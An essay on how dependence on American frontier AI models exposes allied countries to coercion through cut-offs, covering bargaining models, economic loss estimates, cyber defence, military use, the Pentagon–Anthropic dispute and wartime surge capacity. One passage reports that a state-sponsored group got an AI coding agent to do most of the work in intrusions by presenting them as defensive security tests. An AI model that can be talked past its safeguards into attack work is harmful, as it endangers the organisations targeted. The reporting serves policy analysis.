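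A provider may also pass a government's pressure on to its customers. After the US sanctioned the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Microsoft told the UK Parliament that the court itself had decided to disconnect him. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, recounts that Microsoft later corrected this testimony, after reports that it had warned the court to cut him off or lose the service entirely. If those reports are right, sanctions on one person led a private company to threaten the whole court's email service.

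### When a threat works

A government that controls a chokepoint still has to gain something from using it. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) treats economic pressure, like war, as a bargaining problem in which power depends on the outside option, or what each side has if they fail to agree. For a country facing a cut-off, the outside option is managing without the foreign model.

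Let *L* be the target's loss from a cut-off, *p* the chance that the sender (the government making the threat) will carry it out, and *C* the target's loss from conceding. The target does better by conceding if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. The sender would also lose from a cut-off, mainly through lost sales and angry customers, so it will carry out the threat only if it expects to gain more than it loses. The target knows this and takes it into account when estimating *p*.

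The two invented countries from earlier each lose €10 million a day when a cut-off begins. After three weeks, a tested substitute cuts the prepared country's daily loss to €1.5 million, while the unprepared country's loss settles at €8 million a day. Suppose Washington threatens each country with a year-long cut-off unless it repeals a digital tax that brings in €600 million a year. Both governments see an even chance that Washington would carry out the threat.

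| | Prepared country | Unprepared country |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a year's cut-off (*L*) | €730 million | €2.9 billion |
| Expected loss at a 50 percent chance (*p* × *L*) | €365 million | €1.45 billion |
| Cost of conceding (*C*) | €600 million | €600 million |
| Better choice | Refuse | Concede |
| Chance above which conceding is better | About 82 percent | About 21 percent |

The substitute also makes the threat less believable. The tax brings in about €1.6 million a day. Once a cut-off starts, the unprepared country loses €8 million a day to protect that revenue, so it will probably give in quickly, and the sender's companies will lose only a few days of sales. After its first three weeks, the prepared country loses slightly less each day than the tax brings in, so it can hold out indefinitely while the sender's companies keep losing revenue. Washington can foresee this, so it has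 less reason to carry out a threat against the prepared country, which can reasonably put *p* well below 50 percent.

The first three weeks still cost the prepared country €210 million. If Washington were certain to cut off access, a year without it would cost the country more than the tax is worth, and conceding would be cheaper. If the country could switch in five days, the year would cost it about €590 million, and it could refuse even if the cut-off were certain.

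*C* usually includes more than the tax, because a government that gives way once may face another demand next year. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) uses a simple game to show that a sender that expects frequent conflict is readier to use sanctions, but a target that expects it is more reluctant to concede, since a concession strengthens its opponent in later conflicts. US allies expect less conflict with Washington than China does, so they should be easier to coerce, but less so if they come to expect repeated demands.

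*L* varies along the supply chain. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026) notes that fewer than 1 percent of British cloud customers switch provider in a year, whereas software that connects to several models makes it fairly easy to replace one model with another. A threat against a country's cloud services is therefore harder to resist than one against a single model.

Partial diversification can help a good deal. Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant country's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply. Moving a few percent of a critical input to other suppliers therefore adds much more security when one country controls nearly all of it than when the market is already divided. They also warn that countries protecting themselves without coordination can fragment world trade inefficiently.

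A sender may also target the substitute. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) cites reports that the United States has considered restricting its own use of Chinese open models. If Washington asked its allies to do the same, it would control both the British government's main supply and its fallback. The prepared country in the example would then be almost as vulnerable as the unprepared one.

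### Threats that leave no record

If both sides reason this way, the most effective threats to cut off access are never carried out. Drezner (2003) argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should concede before they start, so most successful coercion should end at the threat stage. Similarly, in Lacy and Niou's model in *Economic Sanctions*, the sanctions that governments impose are mostly those unlikely to work, and governments must sometimes impose them anyway.

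A proposal to cut off access can do harm even if it is never adopted. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed barring American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank, which would have cut it off from dollars. Chavez reports that the next day MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure.

A low count of past AI cut-offs does not show that coercion is rare, because a threat can succeed without a cut-off. If a finance minister quietly drops a planned digital tax after a phone call from Washington, the concession will not appear in any list of outages. The same selection effect makes the value of a fallback hard to measure. In the model of *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026), a rival starts coercive bargaining only if it predicts that it can extract a concession,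 so a country with enough protection never receives the threat. An auditor therefore cannot tell whether a reserve prevented a threat or was never needed.

### Intelligence for Ukraine, March 2025

On 28 February 2025 a White House meeting between President Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, ended in a public argument. The United States paused military aid on 3 March, and by 5 March US officials had confirmed that they had paused intelligence sharing too. They wanted Ukraine to commit to negotiations to end the war with Russia. An agreement giving the United States a share in Ukraine's minerals was also still unsigned.

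On 4 March, Zelensky called the meeting regrettable and said he was ready to negotiate. A week later, at talks in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed aid and intelligence sharing the same day. Russia did not accept the ceasefire in full. Ukraine signed the minerals agreement on 30 April.

The bargaining model suggests why the pause won a concession within about a week. Ukraine used American intelligence to detect incoming missiles and find targets, and no ally could replace all of it at a few days' notice. Washington asked for comparatively little, because the ceasefire would bind Ukraine only if Russia agreed to it. The United States also gave up little by pausing, since intelligence for Ukraine is not a commercial product and no American company lost a customer.

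The effect of the intelligence pause is hard to isolate because Washington stopped sending weapons at nearly the same time. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* describes how the cut-off, together with American attacks on European technology rules, led other Europeans to fear that Washington could do something similar to them. Rumours spread that it could disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold to its allies.

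### Chips and digital taxes, August 2025

In the second case, by contrast, Trump threatened countries that had digital taxes, or technology rules he considered unfair to American companies. On 25 August 2025 he wrote on social media that he would impose additional tariffs on these countries and restrict exports of American technology and chips unless they removed the measures. France, for example, taxes the revenue that large online companies earn from local users at 3 percent, and Britain does so at 2 percent.

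The European Commission replied the next day that the European Union had a sovereign right to regulate its own economy. France and Britain still had their digital taxes at the end of the year, and Washington had not restricted chip exports to anyone over such a tax. Carrying out the threat would have cost American companies such as Nvidia sales to rich and friendly customers. It would also have undone part of a trade deal, since the European Union had said in a joint statement with Washington four days before the threat that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

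Two months earlier, the United States had succeeded against the same kind of tax by using trade pressure instead. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. About three-quarters of Canada's exports go to the United States. Tariffs hurt American buyers too, but Washington could threaten them without telling its own chip companies to turn away orders.

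These cases fit the model but are too few to test it properly. The August threat may also have had invisible effects, since a government considering a new digital tax could have decided to wait.

### Whether a deliberate AI cut-off is credible

Reiners (2026) argues in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, that European fears of an American "kill switch" are overblown. He describes the June shutdown as a knee-jerk response to an alleged jailbreak, and says officials used export controls because they had no other tool. If the White House wanted to coerce its allies, he writes, it would have less self-destructive ways than ordering its most profitable companies to shut off their services. The Canadian case is a good example of such a method.

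Reiners adds that Washington needs European support to break China's hold on critical minerals and hopes the world will run on American AI. US officials also know that buyers can switch suppliers. In 2025 they relaxed controls on selling Nvidia chips to China, reasoning that the restrictions were handing the market to the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. A shut-off in Europe would likewise hand the market there to other suppliers. He thinks fear of a shut-off is already doing damage by making cheap Chinese open-weight models more attractive, just as European governments have begun to take the security risks of Chinese technology seriously.

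Tech Policy Press' *Washington could activate a kill switch to terminate European access* describes a deliberate cut-off as a remote possibility and notes that US–EU trade and investment came to €1.6 trillion in 2023. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, finds no sign that the June order was aimed at Europe. The government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans, and the order singled out foreigners because export-control law works that way.

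But this reasoning assumes that the US administration weighs the commercial costs before acting. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, thinks that it did not do so in June. On his reading, the administration was worried about domestic cybersecurity and took the most forceful measure it could use quickly, cutting allies off as "collateral damage" without seriously considering the effect on them. He concludes that neither interdependence nor economic incentives truly bind an administration that decides this way, so no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI.

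Leicht's evidence is a single episode that only partly supports him. Commercial interest didn't prevent the June order. It probably helped end the order, but mainly because American companies had also lost access and lobbied to get it back.

Reiners and Leicht disagree less than their tone suggests. Reiners estimates how likely Washington is to use a cut-off as a weapon, while Leicht estimates how likely allies are to lose access for any reason. The risk of losing access could be worrying even if Washington is unlikely to cut allies off deliberately. Leicht also expects Washington to respond to an allied attempt to build a rival frontier model with pressure over trade and security cooperation. Reiners has the same kind of pressure in mind, which would be easier for Washington to use than a cut-off.

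There is some tension in Reiners's own evidence. He reports that Roberto Viola, the European Union's most senior digital official, made guaranteed access to chips and models his main request in Washington and returned with nothing. Reiners also describes the United States as wanting its allies' loyalty while reserving the right to use its dominance when convenient. A government that was sure it would never cut off access would lose little by promising not to. But governments rarely give up an option without getting something in return, so the refusal is weak evidence of a plan to use it.

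The argument from profits is also much stronger against a general shut-off than against a narrow one. Cutting off AI access for every hospital and bank in France would cost American companies a large market. Making France's cyber defence agency wait three extra months for a new model would cost them almost nothing, and officials could describe the delay as a security review. The UK AI Security Institute's loss of a month of early access was a similarly small disruption. There is no evidence that the US government used it to extract a concession from Britain, but a government that wanted one could use the same method with little loss to its companies. Coercion over AI, if it happens, therefore seems more likely to involve slow approvals than a general shut-off.

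### What the sender loses later

A country that threatens to cut off access may suffer the most harm years later, when its customers have built alternatives. The standard example is the Global Positioning System (GPS), the American military's satellite navigation network. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one, a policy called Selective Availability, and it could deny the signal in a war zone. According to the University of Surrey, the possibility of denial was enough to prompt Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive its GLONASS system and China to build BeiDou. Europe and China had other motives, including contracts for their own industries and, in China's case, the army's need for its own guidance signals.

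The United States tried to reassure GPS users by ending Selective Availability in 2000, but the European Union still approved Galileo's development in 2002. Chavez notes that in 2007 the United States also committed to building future satellites without the feature. The EU continued with Galileo through years of delays, and the system began offering initial services in 2016. China completed BeiDou's global network in 2020. An ordinary phone now uses several of these systems at once, so denying GPS alone would achieve far less than it would have in 1995.

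Farrell and Newman expected something similar in finance. The more a state exploits its hubs, the more others look for ways around them. Farrell and Newman thought US allies were the most likely to succeed, because allies have the money and skills to build credible alternatives. Sim and colleagues therefore advise any government that controls a chokepoint to keep it as a deterrent and not use it routinely.

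The prospect of losing customers in the long run may do little to restrain a government. Galileo took about fourteen years from approval to its first services, and a president who leaves office within four or eight years will be gone before customers leave. A national AI model might also give allies less lasting independence than their own satellite network. A network that locates a phone to within a few metres stays good enough for decades, but the owners of a national model would have to keep paying to stay near the frontier.

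## What losing access would cost the economy, cyber defence and the armed forces

A government deciding whether to resist a threat has to estimate *L*, its loss from a cut-off. The €10 million a day in the earlier example was invented, and nobody can measure the real figure before a long cut-off happens. But trade economists have a standard way to estimate what a country loses when a group of suppliers disappears, using only three numbers.

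### A formula for the economic loss

Let *w* be the share of the country's AI spending that goes to the suppliers it would lose, and *s* be AI's share of all costs in the economy. Let *e* be the elasticity of substitution between suppliers, which measures how readily buyers switch. If one supplier's price rises by 1 percent relative to another's, purchases from it fall by about *e* percent relative to purchases from the other.

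Losing suppliers works like a price rise. The hospital in Lisbon can still buy AI from whoever remains, but it used to spend little with those suppliers because they suited it less, so each euro now buys less useful work. In the formula that Clayton and colleagues use for a basket of foreign inputs, the effective price rises by the factor

(1 − *w*)^(−1/(*e* − 1))

The factor comes from a price index in which the price, raised to the power 1 − *e*, is a sum over suppliers. Each supplier's part of the sum is proportional to its share of spending, so removing suppliers with a combined share of *w* leaves 1 − *w* of the sum. Solving for the price gives the factor, which makes sense only if *e* is above 1. The loss of output is roughly *s* times the natural logarithm of the factor.

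Suppose that AI makes up 1 percent of costs and that American providers, which receive 90 percent of the country's AI spending, all stop serving it. If *e*, the elasticity of substitution between American and other AI services, is 2, the effective price of AI rises tenfold and the country loses about 2.3 percent of its output.

| Elasticity (*e*) | Price factor if *w* = 0.9 | Output loss if *w* = 0.8 | Output loss if *w* = 0.9 | Output loss if *w* = 0.99 |
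|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.6% | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.8% | 1.15% | 2.3% |
| 6 | 1.6 | 0.32% | 0.46% | 0.92% |

These inputs are illustrative. Most countries probably spend less than one percent of costs on AI today, and a country that spends 0.2 percent would lose a fifth as much. Portugal's economy produces roughly €300 billion a year. For a country of that size, a *w* of 0.9 means losing between €1.4 billion and €6.9 billion a year, a range that includes the €2.9 billion lost by the unprepared country in the earlier example.

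The result depends heavily on *e*, and AI models are too new to have a settled estimate. Clayton and colleagues use 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, where good alternatives are hard to find. If *e* for AI is also 1.78, the loss at a *w* of 0.9 is about 3 percent of output. But *e* probably differs between tasks, and should be much higher for summarising patients' notes than for finding software flaws.

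### Where spending misleads

The last step of the formula assumes that as AI gets more expensive, firms keep spending the same share of their budgets on it and use more staff and other inputs instead, which some firms can't do. If the elasticity of substitution between AI and other inputs is 0.5, a tenfold rise in the price of AI reduces output by 4.3 percent instead of 2.3 percent. If firms need AI in a fixed proportion to other inputs, the loss is more than 8 percent. Clayton and colleagues point out that a disruption in finance can cause a large downturn even though finance is a small part of spending. The same could become true of AI if banks, hospitals and freight companies all need it for routine work.

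Spending on AI also doesn't capture the harm that lack of access causes elsewhere. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that firms in a country without advanced models lose protection against a growing cyber threat and become less productive relative to foreign competitors. One successful attack can cost far more than the victim spends on AI. In 2022, ransomware led Costa Rica's government to declare a national emergency.

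Spending figures can also overstate a country's dependence. A ministry that runs a downloaded open-weight model pays for chips and electricity but usually not for the model, so statistics on AI purchases miss much of the AI it uses. The measured *w* is then higher than the true one, and the formula overstates the loss.

### The first weeks

Clayton and colleagues say their measure applies to the medium run, after firms have had time to look for substitutes. In the first days after losing access, many users have no substitute.

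OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the Italian data protection authority took action against the company at the end of March 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a code-sharing platform, in Italy and other European countries. Italian developers' output fell by around half in the first two business days and then recovered. More Italians also began using tools that get around internet blocks.

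*Beyond Code* (2025) found a much smaller effect, a 6.4 percent fall in productivity among Italian open-source developers, but it averaged over the whole ban. The two results may be compatible, because losing half of one's output for two of about 17 working days averages roughly 6 percent, though the studies used different samples and measures. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that less experienced users produced more and better work in the short run without ChatGPT, whose answers were often wrong on complex tasks.

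A cut-off today would probably hurt more than the Italian ban did. In early 2023, ChatGPT helped developers with work they could do themselves, whereas a team that now hands whole tasks to an AI agent would have to take back more of the work. Users would also gain little from disguising their location if the provider checked nationality or had switched the model off for everyone.

### Germany without Russian gas

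Germany faced a similar estimation problem in March 2022. It bought about 55 percent of its gas from Russia, which had just invaded Ukraine. *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) estimated that ending Russian energy imports would cost Germany between 0.5 and 3 percent of GDP in the short run. It assumed that other suppliers and fuels would replace part of the lost gas, leaving the country 30 percent short. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 percent, and the head of the chemicals company BASF warned of the worst crisis since the Second World War.

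Russia began cutting deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany in June and stopped them at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) found that German gas use fell by about 20 percent between July 2022 and March 2023, while GDP fell by 0.4 percent in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Chemical and glass makers cut output by up to 20 percent, but overall industrial production declined only slightly, partly because companies could import gas-intensive products. Moll and Schularick had helped write the original forecast, so they were judging their own work. The paper acknowledges that the change in GDP does not measure the loss from the cut-off, since nobody knows how the economy would have done without it. But the 12 percent forecast could only have been right if Germany would otherwise have grown by around 12 percent.

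The pessimists' main mistake was to underestimate substitution. If factories need gas in a fixed proportion to their output, a 20 percent cut in gas means a 20 percent cut in production. Moll and colleagues calculate that an elasticity of substitution of just 0.05 between gas and other inputs reduces that loss to 2.7 percent. This elasticity does not cover switching between suppliers, since Norwegian gas works as well as Russian gas.

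Like gas, AI accounts for a small share of costs, so a little flexibility should also prevent most of the damage from losing it. But a provider can switch off a hosted model in an evening, whereas Germany had months to fill its gas stores, although Moll and colleagues calculate that it could have managed without that time. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, adds that good policy was crucial, because forecasts like theirs assume that the government leaves people a price incentive to save gas. For AI, this would mean letting prices rise or reserving scarce computing capacity for the work that needs it most.

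Moll and colleagues also think German leaders overestimated their dependence and treated Russia more cautiously than they needed to. In the bargaining model, a government that overestimates *L* will make concessions it could have refused.

### Cyber defence and the race to fix flaws

In cyber defence, the attacker may have the model that the defender has lost. The damage then depends mainly on how long a flaw stays unpatched after the attacker finds it, and an average loss of 1 or 2 percent of output is a poor guide to that.

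Even a short delay in access to a new model may matter for cyber defence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model can find a flaw in a country's tax software after a week of searching, and that the tax office needs four weeks to fix it. If attackers and defenders get the model on the same day, the flaw is open to attack for four weeks. If defenders get it three months after attackers, the flaw is open for about 17 weeks. If defenders get it four weeks before attackers, they can fix the flaw before anyone exploits it.

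However, foreign companies find and fix the flaws in much of a country's software. When Microsoft uses a new model to repair its products, a hospital in Lisbon gets the patch whether or not Portugal has access to the model. Delayed access does more damage to software that only one country uses, such as its tax and benefits systems, because no American company is searching it for flaws.

Attackers can also use models that their targets can't. A ministry that has lost access under an export order will normally comply, but a hostile group may be willing to lie to get past a provider's checks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in September 2025 using Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The group presented the attacks to the agent as defensive security tests, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical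 work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reported in March 2026 on how AI models performed in a simulated attack on a company network. Over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. The best model completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model finished the attack, and defenders could detect the models fairly easily from the noise they made on the network.

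Four months later some models could finish a test of this kind. In July the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest American models did so six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would probably have got less help from them.

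Attackers and defenders can both download Kimi K3, so a country that loses its American models is not much worse off against a criminal gang that also uses Kimi K3. It is in more trouble against a foreign intelligence service with a better model, particularly if models keep improving at the present rate. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* cites the institute's estimate that frontier capabilities now double every four months, rather than every eight as before.

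Government defenders are also starting to depend on foreign models. B2B News' *The kill switch is real* reports that New Zealand's cyber agency had received special access to Mythos, which it wanted mainly to understand how threats were changing. Losing that access would have left the agency knowing less about what attackers could do, but the country's defences would have kept running. Agencies will be more exposed if they hand more of the defending itself to such models. According to FutureScot, Britain's NCSC plans AI agents that look for weaknesses and respond to intrusions at machine speed, and it wants to work with industry and universities on sovereign protection at national level. Such a defence would stop working if access to its model were cut off, unless Britain could run the model itself.

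There is a good argument for funding basic security for critical infrastructure before training an advanced model. A pound spent on basic security buys more protection today, according to the University of Surrey's summary of Woodward and Rogoyski's paper. In the AI-assisted attacks documented so far, the attackers got in through unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. The British government tells businesses to take the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against ordinary ones. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, expects the pressure to install patches quickly to grow as AI makes flaws easier to find, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*.

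If the invented tax office takes six months to install a patch, getting the model three months sooner still leaves the flaw open for six months. But the argument compares basic security with *training* a model, by far the most expensive way to get one. It doesn't rule out spending much less to run a downloaded model, and an agency that already patches quickly has more to gain from a better model.

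### What armed forces rely on

Armed forces increasingly use the same AI as businesses. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, describes how military AI systems rely on commercial cloud services and militaries adapt commercial language models for intelligence analysis, command and targeting. In 2025 NATO bought a version of the American company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data for commanders. More than a dozen US allies fly or have ordered the F-35 fighter, which needs American software updates and regularly revised files on enemy radars and missiles.

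If hosting stops, anything that sends requests to the provider's computers fails the same day. Staff at a headquarters would have to go back to sorting images and summarising reports by hand. If only updates stop, the harm comes more slowly. An F-35 would still fly, but its files on enemy radars would become less accurate each month, and a shortage of spare parts might ground it first. A drone could keep recognising the vehicles its model had learned until the enemy changed their appearance.

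Suppliers have already withheld other military services. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) recounts how Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to Russian ships in Crimea in 2022 because Elon Musk had decided not to activate the Starlink satellite network there. Ukraine had no legal means of making him activate it. In 2026 the American company Planet Labs said it would withhold satellite images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely, at the White House's request. War can also disrupt hosting directly. This year Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that served customers from many countries.

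Gupta worries most about a "soft kill switch", in which a provider slows a model down, makes it less accurate or replaces it with an older version without telling the customer. She writes that a delay of 200 milliseconds could ruin a strike. That would require a weapon to wait for an answer from a distant data centre, and a careful designer would avoid this because an enemy can jam the connection. A slight loss of accuracy in intelligence analysis seems more plausible and would be much harder to notice. A ministry could check for it by regularly giving the model the same test questions and comparing the scores.

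France runs more of its military AI itself than most US allies do. Its defence ministry set up an AI agency in 2024, has a classified supercomputer near Paris that is not connected to the internet, and has an agreement to use models from the French developer Mistral on French infrastructure. The US government could not switch these models off remotely. But the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise built the supercomputer with the French operator Orange, so France may need American approval to expand or replace it.

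France also has this kind of control over its customers. Gupta writes that it sold Rafale fighters to India but kept the source code for the radar, the mission computer and the electronic warfare system, so India needs French permission to make major changes or add its own weapons. A country that replaces an American supplier with a French one still depends on a foreign government, though perhaps one it trusts more.

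Gupta is sceptical of national AI programmes that run on foreign chips. India has deployed more than 38,000 AI processors, all of them foreign, and South Korea is developing its national model on Nvidia chips leased from Korean cloud companies. Because installed chips keep working, her criticism applies more to long disputes than to a sudden crisis.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon has treated a supplier's influence over its own model as a danger. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. He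 gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days.

The government argues that Anthropic's ability to influence its models creates a security risk for military systems that use them. An army that depends on a model doesn't want the developer to decide during an operation what the model will and won't do. The concern applies if Anthropic has its own view of how its model should be used and some means of acting on it, even if it isn't hostile.

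Anthropic replies that this reasoning would cover almost any supplier. In its court petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company objects that the government needs no "evidence of hostility or bad motive" and gains "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also says Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the government could punish American companies for refusing Pentagon demands.

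Courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to a November note by HSF Kramer. On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon and accepted its argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The panel's decision still stood on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that the full court would probably agree to the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

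If the California court is right about the motive, the designation is weaker evidence that the Pentagon feared Anthropic's influence. But the argument that the appeals court accepted applies at least as strongly to an allied defence ministry, which has to consider the US government's influence over an American model as well as the company's. Replacing Claude with another American model would remove only Anthropic's influence. Gupta also notes that Anthropic won an injunction in a US court, while a foreign military customer has no comparable protection.

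The dispute may also affect companies in allied countries. The Law360 legal analysis *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advises the department's contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A European company that makes parts for the Pentagon might face the same decision, even if its own government is happy with Claude.

The Pentagon's deadline also gives a rough idea of how long a military needs to replace a model. OpenAI stepped in within hours of the break with Anthropic, but the department still allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. Anthropic's foreign customers lost Fable less than five hours after the June order.

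## Surge capacity in arms production and latency in nuclear strategy

Replacing a model takes much longer than losing one, so whatever a country uses in the meantime has to exist before the cut-off. In May, a month before the June shutdown, *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) proposed "AI latency", the ability to build or deploy a good-enough substitute model quickly without maintaining a frontier model. The idea comes from two older fields: arms production, where planners prepare factories that can raise output in a war, and nuclear strategy, where some countries stay close to having a weapon without building one.

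### Four ways to hold capacity in reserve

Surge capacity is the ability to raise output quickly in a crisis, built up in normal times. A government that will need far more shells in a war than in peacetime can prepare in four ways, and most governments combine several.

The simplest way to prepare for a surge in demand for shells is to stockpile them, which makes them available at once, but stockpiles run out. Since 2022 the United States has given Ukraine more than three million 155 mm shells, the standard heavy artillery round in NATO armies. Training, testing and foreign sales brought the total drop in US stocks to over 3.6 million, according to Altman (2026) in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*. At the pre-war rate of about 14,000 a month, American factories would need more than 21 years to replace those shells.

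A government can also build a factory and leave it idle. The machines stay in place, but the workers take other jobs and nobody notices faults until a crisis. Running the factory at a low rate avoids both problems but costs more, because somebody has to buy the output in peacetime.

Finally, a government can plan to convert civilian factories to arms production. This costs almost nothing in advance, but planners may find out only during the conversion how much the weapons differ from the factories' usual products.

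### Britain's shadow factories

In the mid-1930s British officials feared that Germany was building military aircraft much faster than Britain. Private companies did not want to pay for factories that would stand empty if peace lasted, so the government financed and owned "shadow factories", which car manufacturers built and ran for a fee (Forbes 2014, *Democracy at a disadvantage*).

Lord Swinton, the air minister, wrote to the car companies on 24 March 1936. By the end of October 1937 five shadow factories in Coventry were making parts for the Bristol Mercury aircraft engine, and in July 1938 the first bomber built entirely in a shadow factory flew, according to Designing Buildings' *Shadow Factories study*. Engine parts thus took about 19 months and an aircraft about 28. Even that pace required the companies to start work before they signed the final contracts in November 1937.

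Planners had assumed that a car plant could make aircraft engines once it replaced some of its machines. By 1938 they knew that such a plant needed fundamentally different equipment. The carmaker Standard adapted easily to the finer tolerances and frequent design changes of aircraft work, but the other large carmakers did much less well.

Skilled workers were the scarcest input. The Air Ministry put the engine factories beside existing car works so that experienced staff could train newcomers. Germany hid many of its shadow factories in forests, out of reach of bombers, and had more trouble finding staff. More than a year before production began, the engineering company Bosch had to send master craftsmen from Stuttgart to Hildesheim, hundreds of kilometres away, to train unskilled workers.

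Britain's choice also had a drawback, because each Coventry factory made a different part of the same engine and a bomb on one could stop production at all of them. Swinton pointed this out in March 1936 but let the plan go ahead to save time. When the ministry set up a second group of factories, it arranged them in two pairs, and each pair could make the complete engine. German bombers badly damaged the Coventry works in November 1940, but the stoppages were temporary.

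The ministry also expanded the stages of production in the wrong order. Hornby (1958) recounts in *Factories and Plant*, a volume of the official British war history, that the ministry first approved the factories for final assembly. By the spring of 1939 it had authorised enough building to double the floor space of the airframe factories. It then estimated that it would need another £30 million of investment to supply those factories with enough engines, propellers, instruments and other components. That work was still unfinished when war broke out.

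Shadow firms made 12 percent of Britain's wartime aircraft, including over 45 percent of its heavy bombers. Counting the giant Spitfire factory at Castle Bromwich raises the share to 22 percent. A carmaker planned and built that factory, but the aircraft company Vickers took it over in May 1940, just before production began. Existing aircraft companies built the rest, so most of the surge came from firms that already knew the work. At the wartime peak, their new factories employed about 75,000 people, while their other factories, mainly pre-war ones that had grown greatly, employed about 180,000. Britain's output rose from 893 military aircraft in 1935 to 26,461 aircraft in 1944, and all but two of the 24 aircraft companies producing in 1944 had already been in the business in 1936.

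### Artillery shells since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine, the US Army set out to raise its output of 155 mm shells from about 14,000 a month to 100,000 by October 2025. It had spent $4.5 billion on production by September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026). Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025) reported that in June 2025 the Army was making 40,000 shells a month and expected to miss its target date by only a few months. But in March 2026 output was 36,000 a month, according to the Pentagon inspector general's figures in Army Times (2026).

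One factory forges the metal body of a shell, and another fills it with explosive and packs it, so the slower stage limits output. The Army is on course to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. Its three working suppliers of metal bodies will reach only 71,000 a month, which would leave about half of the filling capacity unused.

A $469 million plant in Mesquite, Texas, was supposed to make another 30,000 shell bodies a month. It opened in May 2024 but by March 2026 had not made one that met the Army's specifications. Its operator, General Dynamics, had bought machinery designed for an older shell, the M107, and tried to adapt it to the M795, which is slightly longer and heavier. The Army knew this was risky but accepted it because new equipment would have taken longer to get. A former employee told ProPublica that the plant had no standard practice and that men took turns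 hitting a machine with a sledgehammer. The company missed eight deadlines. It has now agreed to put its own money into finishing the plant, according to Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

Europe had a similar shortfall. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within twelve months, and it delivered about half of them in that time. The scarcest inputs were explosives and propellant, the powder that drives the shell out of the gun. A €500 million EU programme aimed to raise production capacity to two million shells a year by the end of 2025, and nearly three-quarters of the money went to those two inputs. Companies are still adding plants. The Slovak ammunition maker ZVS and the French explosives company Eurenco have agreed to build one together in Slovakia, as Defence Industry Europe's *CSG secures nearly €300 million contract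 to supply large-calibre artillery ammunition* notes.

The input that limits production can also change. Roaten reports in *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding* that an American army official was still worried about explosives and propellants when the Mesquite plant opened. Two years later, metal bodies were the limit. A planner who identifies the bottleneck once and pays to remove it may therefore get much less extra output than expected.

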